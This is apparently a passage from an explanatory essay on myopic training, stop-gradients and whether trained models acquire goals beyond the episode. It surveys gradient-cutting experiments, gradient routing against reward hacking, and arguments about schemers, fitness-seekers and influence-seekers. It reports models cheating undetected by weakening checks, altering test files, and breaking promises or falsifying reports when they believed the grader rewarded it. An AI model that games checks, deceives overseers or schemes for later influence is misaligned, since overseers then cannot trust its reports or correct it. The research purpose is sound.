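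It isn't always obvious which kind of training one has. In the same discussion, a commenter, Ofer, described an algorithm that checks after each episode whether the network achieved its goal and, if it didn't, replaces all its parameters with random ones. Each check uses only the latest episode, but over time the algorithm favours networks that make their own future episodes easier. A network that succeeds 90% of the time lasts ten episodes on average, while one that raises its success rate to 99% lasts a hundred. Ofer later withdrew the suggestion that this reasoning applies to gradient descent, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

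Dai asked how anyone could recognize such an algorithm without simulating it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but he suggested asking whether a given property makes the algorithm more likely to produce policies that have it. If the property is bringing about high reward in future episodes, the answer is clearly yes for Ofer's algorithm. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism that would have this effect in the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms, and he said that most are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing reward within each episode. The more recent behavioral selection model extends this kind of question to a model's motivations.

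A pipeline with several steps can contain both inner and outer failures. In the two-oracle example, gradient descent on historical data produced a score-seeker even though nothing had rewarded it for steering outcomes. This was an inner failure. The score-seeker then did better in the live test because it steered outcomes, which was an outer failure. The developers could correct the test by checking whether events given a probability of 1 always happen. The score-seeker would fail this check because the events it gives a probability of 1 happen only 80% of the time. But the correction would only change which oracle the developers release. If every candidate were a score-seeker, a better test could reject them all without producing an honest one.

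## What do experiments that cut gradients inside networks show?

The learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests were too simple to plan. Experiments on transformers give better evidence about how cutting gradients affects a network's computation, because researchers can block gradients between two parts of a network and measure what the network fails to learn. Language models are well suited to these experiments because what a model computes at one point in a text can help it later in the same text.

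### Which terms the cut removes

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in a text. At each position it computes lists of numbers called hidden states, which it can use at later positions through a mechanism called attention. Computation at position 3 can therefore improve the prediction at position 10, even if it doesn't improve the prediction at position 3.

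Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained transformers without sending gradients back along this route. To define the cut, they treat each position $i$ as having its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters, although in practice all the copies are equal. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

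Each term measures how the computation at position $i$ affects the loss at position $j$. A three-token text has six terms. Three measure how a position affects its own loss. The other three measure how position 1 affects the losses at positions 2 and 3, and how position 2 affects the loss at position 3. Myopic training drops every term in which $i$ is less than $j$.

Wu and colleagues mostly used 64-token texts, for which myopic training keeps 64 terms of the gradient and drops 2,016. The change is smaller than these counts suggest. When they measured both parts of the gradient while training a 410-million-parameter model, the part that myopic training keeps was consistently larger.

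The software makes the cut by giving later positions a copy of the earlier hidden states that gradients can't pass through. The copy has the same values, and a later position's loss still trains the weights that read them. But the earlier position gets no training signal from that loss for producing hidden states that are useful later.

If this training settles, it settles at parameters $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

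$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

In other words, no change to the present computation would help while the earlier states stay as they are. This condition has the same form as performative stability, with the network's own earlier states in place of people's reactions. Wu and colleagues prove convergence for smooth, strongly convex losses that depend more on the present computation than on earlier ones. Transformers don't have convex losses, so the theorem is only a rough guide to them.

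### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers already knew that hidden states carry information about later tokens. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for this. Under pre-caching, the network computes some features because they will help later, even though they are useless for the present prediction. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help most now also happen to help later, so the network prepares for later tokens without any training signal to do so.

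The myopia gap is the lowest loss that any myopic model can reach, minus the lowest loss that any model can reach. A large gap means that good performance depends on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues estimate the gap by training one model myopically and another normally, then comparing their losses.

They first built a task that should require pre-caching. At each position $n$ the network sees a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$. If the switch is 0, the right answer is just $x_n$. If it is 1, the answer is

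$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

which depends on the ten previous numbers. A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position in its first layer, where it is no use yet, and adding up ten stored values in its second layer when the switch calls for them. Without stored values, the second layer would have to compute a complicated function of ten numbers all at once.

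| p | Chance that a stored value is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, gradients cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by $p$ to make the rows comparable, and a model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26. At $p = 0.3$, ordinary training almost solves the task, while the cut model does only slightly better than always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to store the values even at $p = 0.01$, where nine in ten of them are never used. Simple classifiers could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from its first layer, but the sines of earlier numbers only from its second.

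The cut removed the reward for storing the sine without penalizing it, and the network apparently never learned to store it. This gives some support to Byrnes's view that a network is unlikely to develop machinery that training doesn't reward.

### How much language models depend on it

The result was very different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million short texts. Its cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss for language models, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with the cut. A model that could not read earlier positions scored 5.33. Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the model trained with the cut achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94%. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little to read, and fell behind later.

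A small gap could also arise if an ordinary model gave up a lot of accuracy at each position to help later predictions and gained slightly more in return. To test this, Wu and colleagues froze the ordinary model and trained a second one that read the frozen model's hidden states for all earlier positions. Training didn't reward the second model for preparing for later positions, because they never read its states. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. So at this scale, ordinary training sacrifices very little present accuracy for later predictions, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation.

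Wu and colleagues compared models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They didn't have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from checkpoints produced by ordinary training. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how badly the cut disrupted existing abilities, rather than what a large model would have learned with the cut in place from the start.

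The effect of the cut also depends on the task. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, a GPT-2-sized model got 99% right with ordinary training and 26% with the cut. Adding meaningless zeros to the inputs gives a network extra positions at which to compute. The ordinary model improved with the zeros, but the cut model's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cut model's training gave no reward for useful computation while predicting a zero, and that the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

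### Features that cross the cut through shared weights

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify a third way, which they call circuit sharing, for a network to acquire features that don't help with the immediate prediction. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps with the immediate prediction at position 50, training strengthens the weights that compute it. Those weights then also compute it at position 5, where it may be useful only later. Cutting gradients between positions doesn't stop this.

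One experiment used a task in which the first half of each sequence is random and the second half repeats whichever tokens were most common in the first. Counting tokens doesn't help predict the random half, but ordinary models keep a count there anyway. Cutting gradients between positions weakened the count, as did using separate weights for the two halves. The count was most fragile with both changes.

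In a less artificial example, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also learns to represent the board, including squares that don't affect the next move. Rofin and colleagues split each training step into its parts and estimated how much each part had contributed to representing those squares. The contribution from the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching contributed between 0.55 and 3.05 on their scale, and circuit sharing between 2.93 and 9.91 (95% intervals). So most of the signal for these features probably came through circuit sharing, which a stop-gradient between positions would not have blocked.

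Together, the two papers suggest that such a cut removes computation rewarded only for its effects on the other side, such as the stored sines, and leaves computation that is rewarded in some other way. This matters for the argument about inner optimizers because planning is often rewarded within a single answer, so a cut between answers would leave it in place. A preference for effects beyond the cut would have to develop along with the planner, as Hubinger expects, but neither paper tests whether preferences spread the way features do.

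Rofin and colleagues also found a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues had. On simple children's stories, tiny models reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with the cut. The cut barely affected grammatical features, but a feature tracking position in the story seemed to depend on pre-caching. One reason for the larger gap may be where they placed the stop-gradient. Wu and colleagues stop the hidden states before the reading weights act on them, so those weights still learn from later positions. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the result after those weights have acted, which prevents the weights from learning from later positions too. The models and texts also differed, so the placement can explain at most part of the larger gap.

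Rofin and colleagues switched off individual features in a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The features with unusually large or small effects on later tokens often concerned code and other formal text. But the features most useful for guessing tokens ahead of time tended to have relatively less influence on later predictions, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This result describes the typical feature and relies on simple predictors that look up to five tokens further ahead. It could miss a few features that matter a great deal, such as the planned rhymes that other researchers have found in some models.

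### Hidden states are not the outside world

These experiments don't test whether a stop-gradient keeps a network from steering events. They block the gradient path from a network's hidden states to its own later predictions. The text is fixed in advance, so a prediction at position 5 can't change the token at position 6. When a traffic forecast changes the traffic, the blocked path runs through drivers, and the network can benefit from that path only by outputting a different forecast.

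A language model does get a path of that kind when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its later input. It could choose a dull word because dull words are easier to continue. Training on fixed documents never rewards or punishes that choice, whether or not gradients are cut between positions. A direct test would train a model myopically, have it generate text, and check whether it gives up accuracy on one token to make later tokens more predictable. The model would also need to be capable of planning this.

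### Reading from memory without credit

Transformer-XL, a practical language model, has a similar cut. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, designed it to use long texts without computing gradients through all of them. The model processes a text in segments, saves the hidden states of each segment, and reads them through a stop-gradient while it processes the next. Information therefore passes between segments without gradients flowing back. Each layer can read the saved states of the layer below, so with $N$ layers and segments of length $L$, the distance information can travel grows roughly in proportion to $N \times L$. Transformer-XL learned dependencies 450% longer than those of an ordinary transformer.

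So a network can come to rely on information from across a stop-gradient, even though no gradient trains the earlier segment to supply it. The later segment learns to use whatever information the earlier one passes on, and shared weights help make that information useful. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) makes the same point about networks that carry a state from step to step. Even if the gradient goes back only one step, these networks can learn longer dependencies indirectly, because the state may preserve earlier information.

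*Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) describes a transformer that passes special memory tokens between segments and lets gradients flow back through them. The model beat Transformer-XL at copying and reversing sequences split into many segments. With nine segments, Transformer-XL did little better than a model with no memory. In that comparison, Bulatov and colleagues had switched off gradients between segments in their own model too, so its advantage must have come from the design of the memory rather than from those gradients. Its memory carried useful information that no later segment's loss had trained it to write, although one might expect the missing gradients to matter more when a network has to decide what to remember.

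It is also easy to cut gradients incompletely. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a network that passes forward both a running state and a cache of earlier values. If a developer stops the gradient through only one of them, it may still flow through the other. This does no harm in these systems, since engineers cut gradients mainly to save memory and time, but it would matter if a developer were relying on the cut to remove an incentive.

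### Choosing which parameters learn

Gradient routing uses stop-gradients for a purpose closer to safety. Researchers choose, for each piece of training data, which part of the network may learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing a layer's output $a$ with

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a).$$

The value is $a$ for any mask $m$, so the forward pass doesn't change. The gradient flows as usual when $m = 1$ and stops when $m = 0$. If all the data about a dangerous subject can update only one region of the network, developers can delete that region after training.

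The method can work even when developers have labelled only some of the relevant data. Cloud and colleagues propose that this happens through "absorption", in which the chosen region first learns features from the labelled examples. These features then reduce the error on unlabelled examples too, so, on their account, the rest of the network is less likely to learn them.

Cloud and colleagues also tested gradient routing on an agent that moved around a small grid with a diamond, which it was supposed to reach, and a ghost, which it was supposed to avoid. The supervisor could only sometimes see which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could tell when. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when the supervisor could see and to go to a nearby ghost otherwise. With gradient routing, they trained separate diamond and ghost modules and then used only the diamond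 module. With 5% of squares supervised, this did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much supervision.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that stopping the gradient through a layer's activations still allows some weights outside the chosen region to change. They instead compute the full gradient and then set it to zero for every parameter that the data shouldn't update. They trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to a removable region. Less Spanish from unlabelled examples leaked outside that region in larger models, at least between 8 million and 64 million parameters.

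The largest test so far concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a method its developers didn't intend. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it also had to return the code that checked its answer. It could cheat by making the check trivial, which their monitor always caught, or by removing a rule from the check, which the monitor never caught. They added two sets of new neurons to the model, one of which they planned to delete. Ordinary examples updated both sets, while examples the monitor flagged updated only the set to be deleted.

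| Training method | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Penalty when the monitor detects cheating | about 26%, by the undetected method |
| Two sets of neurons, no routing, one set deleted | about 22% |
| Routing, before deletion | up to 38%, by the detected method |
| Routing, after deletion | nearly zero |

The third row is the most relevant to stop-gradients. With the routing in place, the whole network still learned to cheat and did so often. The stop-gradients determined where in the network the cheating was learned, and the deletion then removed it by changing the forward computation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related method for models built from many specialist subnetworks. It also combines a gradient mask with a forward mask, which shuts out the removable subnetworks on general data.

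Ward and colleagues aren't sure why the undetected kind of cheating disappeared as well. In the arithmetic task, the simplest explanation is that the model already had one easy way to cheat and so never explored the other. That can't explain a second experiment, in which they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on fixed examples of coding work. It never cheated when prompted to, whereas a model trained only on honest examples cheated about 30% of the time. They did only one training run per method and tested on 99 tasks. Absorption might explain the result, but their evidence for absorption was weak, and they warn that the method fails if what the removable part learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to the undetected kind.

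Using this against an inner optimizer would require some flagged examples of it pursuing the wrong objective. A monitor that reads only outputs couldn't flag the score-seeking oracle on historical data, because there it gives the same answers as the honest oracle.

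## What goals do models trained on single episodes have?

Besides a score-seeking oracle, the training loss may fail to reveal a model whose goals include effects that come after an episode ends. Training doesn't reward those effects, but the model may still behave well for as long as training lasts. Researchers have mostly had to rely on argument to judge how likely such goals are, although in 2026 some measured a closely related tendency in large language models.

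### Two periods of time

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether ordinary training would produce "schemers", models that perform well in training because this will help them, or other AIs, gain power later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to the end of June, the episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because no update responds to anything that happens after June.

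Developers often use "episode" for any natural-looking unit, such as a conversation with a user, but this unit may not match the period that training covers. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, each step looked like an episode, but population-based training still favoured learners that gave up reward on one step to gain more on the next.

A model trained on single episodes may still come to care about what happens after the episode ends. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to value gold coins at any time. If it never gets a chance to trade coins now for coins later, this goal earns the same reward as valuing only the coins it collects within the ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who try to affect the world a trillion years from now.

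A goal can also stay within the episode without mentioning time. A model might value honesty as a property of its answers and not care what the answers lead to. So Hubinger's point that a time limit makes a goal longer to state doesn't always apply, because "give an honest forecast" needs no time limit.

### Why a goal might outlast the episode

Carlsmith's simplest reason to expect longer-range goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem could learn the goal of getting it solved, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes.

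Models also may not measure time as people do. During training, an AI personal assistant might learn to finish each task within 100 clicks. With real users, 100 clicks could take weeks, so a goal that fits within one episode when measured in clicks would last far longer than an episode in calendar time.

Long-range goals could also come from reflection. A model might start out with a mix of habits and impulses that favour gold coins, then reflect on what it "really wants" and decide that it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this possibility, because many people never reflect in this way, and those who do often keep their short-term goals. He worries that AI safety researchers, many of whom care a lot about the distant future, may assume too readily that any rational mind would come to care about it too.

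The main reason to doubt that such goals will last, which Dai gave, is that training penalizes any sacrifice of present reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem in the next century, it gets a low score. Developers can use this by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and training against the choice if it accepts.

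According to *Scheming AIs*, this works best before the model has situational awareness, which means understanding that it is in training and what training rewards. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might turn down the trade to protect its goal. Training also leaves some slack, so a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum reward may survive.

In all these cases, the long-range goal arises for some other reason and training then fails to remove it. Carlsmith also considers whether gradient descent might extend a goal's time horizon because doing so would improve the score. Suppose a research assistant's curiosity is limited to the episode and sometimes distracts it from its task. If its curiosity extended over years, and the assistant understood its training, it might do the task properly now so that training would not change its curiosity.

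This is difficult because gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve the reward. Extending the curiosity from an hour to an hour and a minute wouldn't give the assistant a reason to play along. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him devoted to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, because people have poor intuitions about what many small steps can achieve. For example, some people once thought that eyes couldn't evolve. Still, this route seems less likely than one in which a long-range goal arises as a by-product and then survives.

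### Longer episodes and longer tasks

If developers train a model on month-long episodes, an update can depend on what happened a month after an action, but not on what happens in the far future. Training still penalizes the model for giving up reward within the month for something later. The basic argument against goals that extend beyond the episode is therefore as strong for month-long episodes as for five-minute ones.

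Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that goals extending beyond the episode are somewhat more likely when episodes are longer. If a network's goals are mixed up with its habits and beliefs, turning it into a schemer requires changing more than its goals. The network also needs to be used to thinking about distant consequences and to have good models of them, and training on month-long episodes would provide much of this. He also has a vague intuition, which he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to drop the time limit entirely. Simplicity doesn't obviously support this intuition, since "a month" isn't clearly more complicated than "five minutes".

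Developers may want a goal that outlasts the episode. A company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year before every update. It could instead have supervisors judge each action now by how much profit they expect it to bring. The gradients then depend on forecast profit rather than actual profit. Perfect forecasts could produce the same updates as waiting would. So training can reward an action for effects that would come long after training stops.

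The model might learn to care about profit, or it might just learn to impress the supervisors. Even if it learns a long-term goal, supervisors may not be able to tell which one. They might see that a plan looks profitable over three years but miss harm to others that training on the real results could have revealed. Carlsmith concludes that training for long-term goals makes the kind of goals that motivate scheming more likely, whether developers use long episodes or short ones.

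### Selecting motivations by the behaviour they cause

Each of these arguments covers one route. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a more general way to compare the motivations a network might have. In this model, a motivation gains influence over a network when the behaviour it causes leads training, or the developers, to strengthen it. A motivation here is a computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. This definition describes how the network behaves and doesn't assume that the network stores its goals in a separate part.

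To apply the model, one draws a causal diagram from the network's actions to its influence in deployment. For a simple coding agent, an action affects how many tests pass and how highly a scoring network rates the code. These determine the reward, which determines which motivations the update strengthens. One then asks what each candidate motivation would make the agent do, and how much that would increase the motivation's own influence.

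Suppose an agent wants the reward recorded in its log files to be high. If the best it can do is pass more tests, this raises both the logged reward and the reward used in training, so training strengthens the motivation. If the agent can edit the log, it will do that instead, which doesn't affect the training update. Whether training strengthens the motivation therefore depends on the agent's abilities as well as its goal.

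Three broad classes of motivation do as well as possible under this simplified model:

- Fitness-seekers value being selected, or something that leads to it closely, such as reward.
- Schemers value something that being selected makes possible. In the standard example, an agent wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, so it needs power after deployment, so it behaves in whatever way will get it deployed.
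- Some networks have a mixture of narrow motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering users in conversation. With the right weights, these motives add up to the highest-scoring behaviour in training.

A stop-gradient that blocks a path from an outcome to the update can reduce the advantage of motivations that produce that outcome. But a schemer has a goal, such as making paperclips, that it plans to pursue after selection, and training never needed to reward that goal. Cutting the links between outcomes and reward therefore doesn't make scheming less fit, because the schemer will pursue whatever still gets it selected. Mallen and Shlegeris make this point about methods that reward a model's steps instead of its results.

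### Which motivations value later effects?

Mallen distinguished several kinds of fitness-seeker in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). The most familiar is a reward-seeker that cares about reward on the current episode. In this account, an episode is the set of actions that share a reward, so it needn't match a single conversation. If a model does a task and then gets a separate reward for checking its own work, the work and the check are two episodes. A model that thought of its whole deployment as one episode could have much larger ambitions while still caring only about reward on the current episode.

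A narrower fitness-seeker cares only about the return on its current action. In reinforcement learning, the return at time $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode, with every action credited equally. In that case, the two motivations lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour if training adjusts the credit for each action separately.

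Another kind of model pursues influence in deployment for its own sake and will give up reward to get it. Training can favour this goal directly, because some algorithms limit how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Past that limit, more reward brings no more influence, so a motivation aimed at influence could do slightly better than one aimed at reward.

| What the network values | Does it steer the outcome behind its score? | Does it value effects on later training or deployment? |
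|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Yes, if this raises the reward | No |
| Return on the current action | Yes, if this raises the return | No |
| Influence in deployment | If this helps it get selected | Yes, for its own sake |
| A long-term goal (schemer) | If this serves the goal | Yes, as a means |
| A mixture of narrow motives | Depends on the motives | Usually not |

The first row includes the score-seeking oracle, so a model doesn't need to care about the future to exploit a path that a stop-gradient blocks within the episode. Only influence-seekers and schemers value the model's later parameters or deployment in themselves. A reward-seeker might still respond to rewards that arrive much later if it thinks they count towards its present score.

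Mallen describes an "honest test" that could in theory separate these cases. Developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts the offer even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, while an influence-seeker declines because it wants to be deployed. In practice the model might not believe the offer, especially if developers have previously trained it not to accept such offers.

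The test also selects among models. If developers keep discarding models that take the reward, they may end up with an aligned model, or with an influence-seeker or schemer that passes because it cares about what happens later. Developers trying to remove short-sighted misbehaviour could therefore select for longer-range goals without noticing.

Real networks will probably have mixed motivations, and a small long-term component can matter more than its weight suggests. Suppose a network gives 99% of its weight to present reward and 1% to some long-term goal. If two actions earn the same present reward, the long-term goal determines which one it chooses. The network would still take a large present reward offered as bait in an honest test, but it might quietly undermine a later model when doing so reduces its present reward very little.

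Reward-seekers may also pursue reward beyond the current episode. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), Anders Cairns Woodruff points out that a model learns from text that describes an AI as a single thing with a single name. Early in reinforcement learning, the model may therefore pursue reward for every running copy of itself. This wider goal could survive if little in training selects against it. It could also survive if the model performs well in order to protect the goal, which Woodruff considers moderately likely.

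### Priors and reflection

All three classes can fit training equally well, so the behavioral selection model alone doesn't determine which to expect. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore look at other features of training, which they call implicit priors. A single general goal may be simpler than many narrow ones. Narrow motives are faster to act on, since a schemer has to reason from a goal such as making paperclips to the task at hand. Training might also turn a schemer into an ordinary reward-seeker. If it never has to do anything except earn reward, the part of it that encodes its original reason for seeking reward may fade.

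A counting argument suggests that training may be more likely to produce a schemer than a reward-seeker, because very many long-term goals would motivate scheming and relatively few goals amount to seeking reward. One commenter objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they are based on the prior of neural networks, meaning how likely training is to find each kind of network. This objection seems right. If there were a thousand scheming goals, each a ten-thousandth as likely as reward-seeking, schemers would be a tenth as likely as reward-seekers overall.

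Oliver Habryka raised a different objection, that the model leaves out reflection. He expects reflection to be one of the main things that shape the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen agreed in a later clarification, writing that it might even be the dominant cause. Mallen also expects motivations to change through a kind of cultural evolution once AIs can share memories and learn continually. This could matter a lot, since culture explains much about human motives that selection on our ancestors' behaviour does not.

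*Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons why short-sighted goals may not last under reflection. A network with a goal such as "maximize current reward" has little reason to pass that goal on to its future self, so any long-term goals mixed in with it may prevail. It also isn't clear what "reward" would mean to an AI that had full control over how it was rewarded.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) extends this to many copies of a model working at once. If one copy adopts an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, it could spread the goal to others through shared memory, and this might need to happen only once. The piece also says that today's misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. For example, models hard-code expected test answers or train on the test set. It describes many fitness-seeking goals as short-term in calendar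 time, because training performance never depended on what happened years later.

Finding that a model is short-sighted at the end of training would be useful evidence about its goals at that point, but weaker evidence about what it will value after months of deployment. Reflection could also lead a model to keep its short-term goals, as it does for many people, so this uncertainty doesn't favour scheming in particular.

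### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that wants to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will behave like one that wants to do what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

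They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test and respond to that. Instead they trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described a fictional world. In one version, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. The measure is how much more often the first copy uses the style:

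$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - R(\text{grader against, leadership for}).$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers that use the style. The grader and leadership need to have conflicting preferences because, in early experiments with only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A change in style therefore didn't reveal whose preference they were trying to satisfy.

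To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to not having trained that version well enough.

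They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairings of four parties and two directions of preference. The fourth party was a fictional EU law, used as a control. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during reinforcement learning, while preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on some others.

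Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
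|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint showed a similarly large difference when the researchers gave it a reason to falsify regulatory reports. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it predicted that honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by rewarding them for passing tests. Both had learned to pass by altering the test files. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the rise suggests that the models had learned a more general tendency to please graders.

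The o3 results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra training produces a new model and may change more than the intended beliefs. A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents. More capable models might recognize planted beliefs and ignore them. Because these checkpoints had no safety training, the figures don't show how the released o3 would behave.

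*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account of the study, points to related findings from Anthropic. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

### Present reward or later effects

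The study gives fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't show why the model cares about the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both models would break the promise when they thought the grader rewarded breaking it.

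In other research, some models have considered how training might change their values and adjusted their behaviour to prevent it. So current models can be concerned about later effects on themselves, but that doesn't show that this concern explains the o3 results.

The same method could perhaps separate the two motives if researchers changed a model's beliefs about what follows from a high score. They could teach one copy of the model that high scorers get deployed and another copy that high scorers get retrained. A model that cared only about its present score would aim high in both cases, while one that wanted influence in deployment would aim high in the first case and hold back in the second.

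## Can an agent that values only present reward still act for later ones?

A model that cares only about its present score, and not about its later parameters or deployment, might still act in ways that serve later episodes. An agent's behaviour depends on how it thinks its choices relate to its rewards, as well as on which rewards it values.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post that Hubinger co-wrote, gives the standard example. An agent can press a button or not. Pressing gives it +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. The agent wants exactly the reward that the environment gives and cares only about the current episode, so one would expect it to press every time. In the post, refraining stands in for deception, since a deceptive model also gives up reward now to get more later. A safe agent therefore reliably presses, but several lines of reasoning could lead even a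 short-sighted agent to refrain.

### Matching a predecessor

The agent's reward in each episode depends on its own choice and on what its predecessor did in the episode before.

| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | +1 | −9 |
| Agent refrains | 0 | −10 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both columns, and the agent cannot change what the predecessor has already chosen. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, the agent should therefore press.

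But the predecessor was probably almost the same network facing the same button. If the two always choose alike, the only possible results are −9 when both press and 0 when both refrain. An agent that expects this will refrain because it expects to be 9 better off, even if it doesn't care about its successor. This reasoning is called superrationality.

The reasoning holds under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. It also holds under functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other copies of the agent also run, and under updateless decision theory, which follows whatever policy would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation.

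Evidential reasoning can favour refraining even if the agent is unsure that its predecessor made the same choice. If it thinks the choices match with probability $q$, it expects $1 - 10q$ from pressing and $-10(1-q)$ from refraining, so refraining is better once $q$ is above 55%. But if the agent can see whether the −10 has arrived, its choice gives it no further evidence about its predecessor, so an evidential agent presses, while an updateless agent would still refrain.

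The same reasoning could lead a myopic agent trained to imitate a human to give the human a simple plan, which makes later imitation easier. If the agent expects its predecessors to choose as it does, then choosing the simple plan lets it expect that they did too, and that its present task is easier as a result. One hope for myopia is that it would stop an imitator from giving simple plans just to make later imitation easier.

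### Not knowing which step it is

Now suppose that pressing lowers the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, including the agent that presses if it is past that step. An agent that gives probability $p$ to being past step 1,000 expects to gain $1 - 10p$ from pressing, so it won't press if $p$ is above 10%.

Refraining from pressing requires no unusual decision theory. If the agent is at step 1,500, pressing lowers its own reward, so a causal agent would also refrain. If a late press instead harmed only later agents, a causal agent would press at any step, and only an agent that expected others to choose as it does would refrain.

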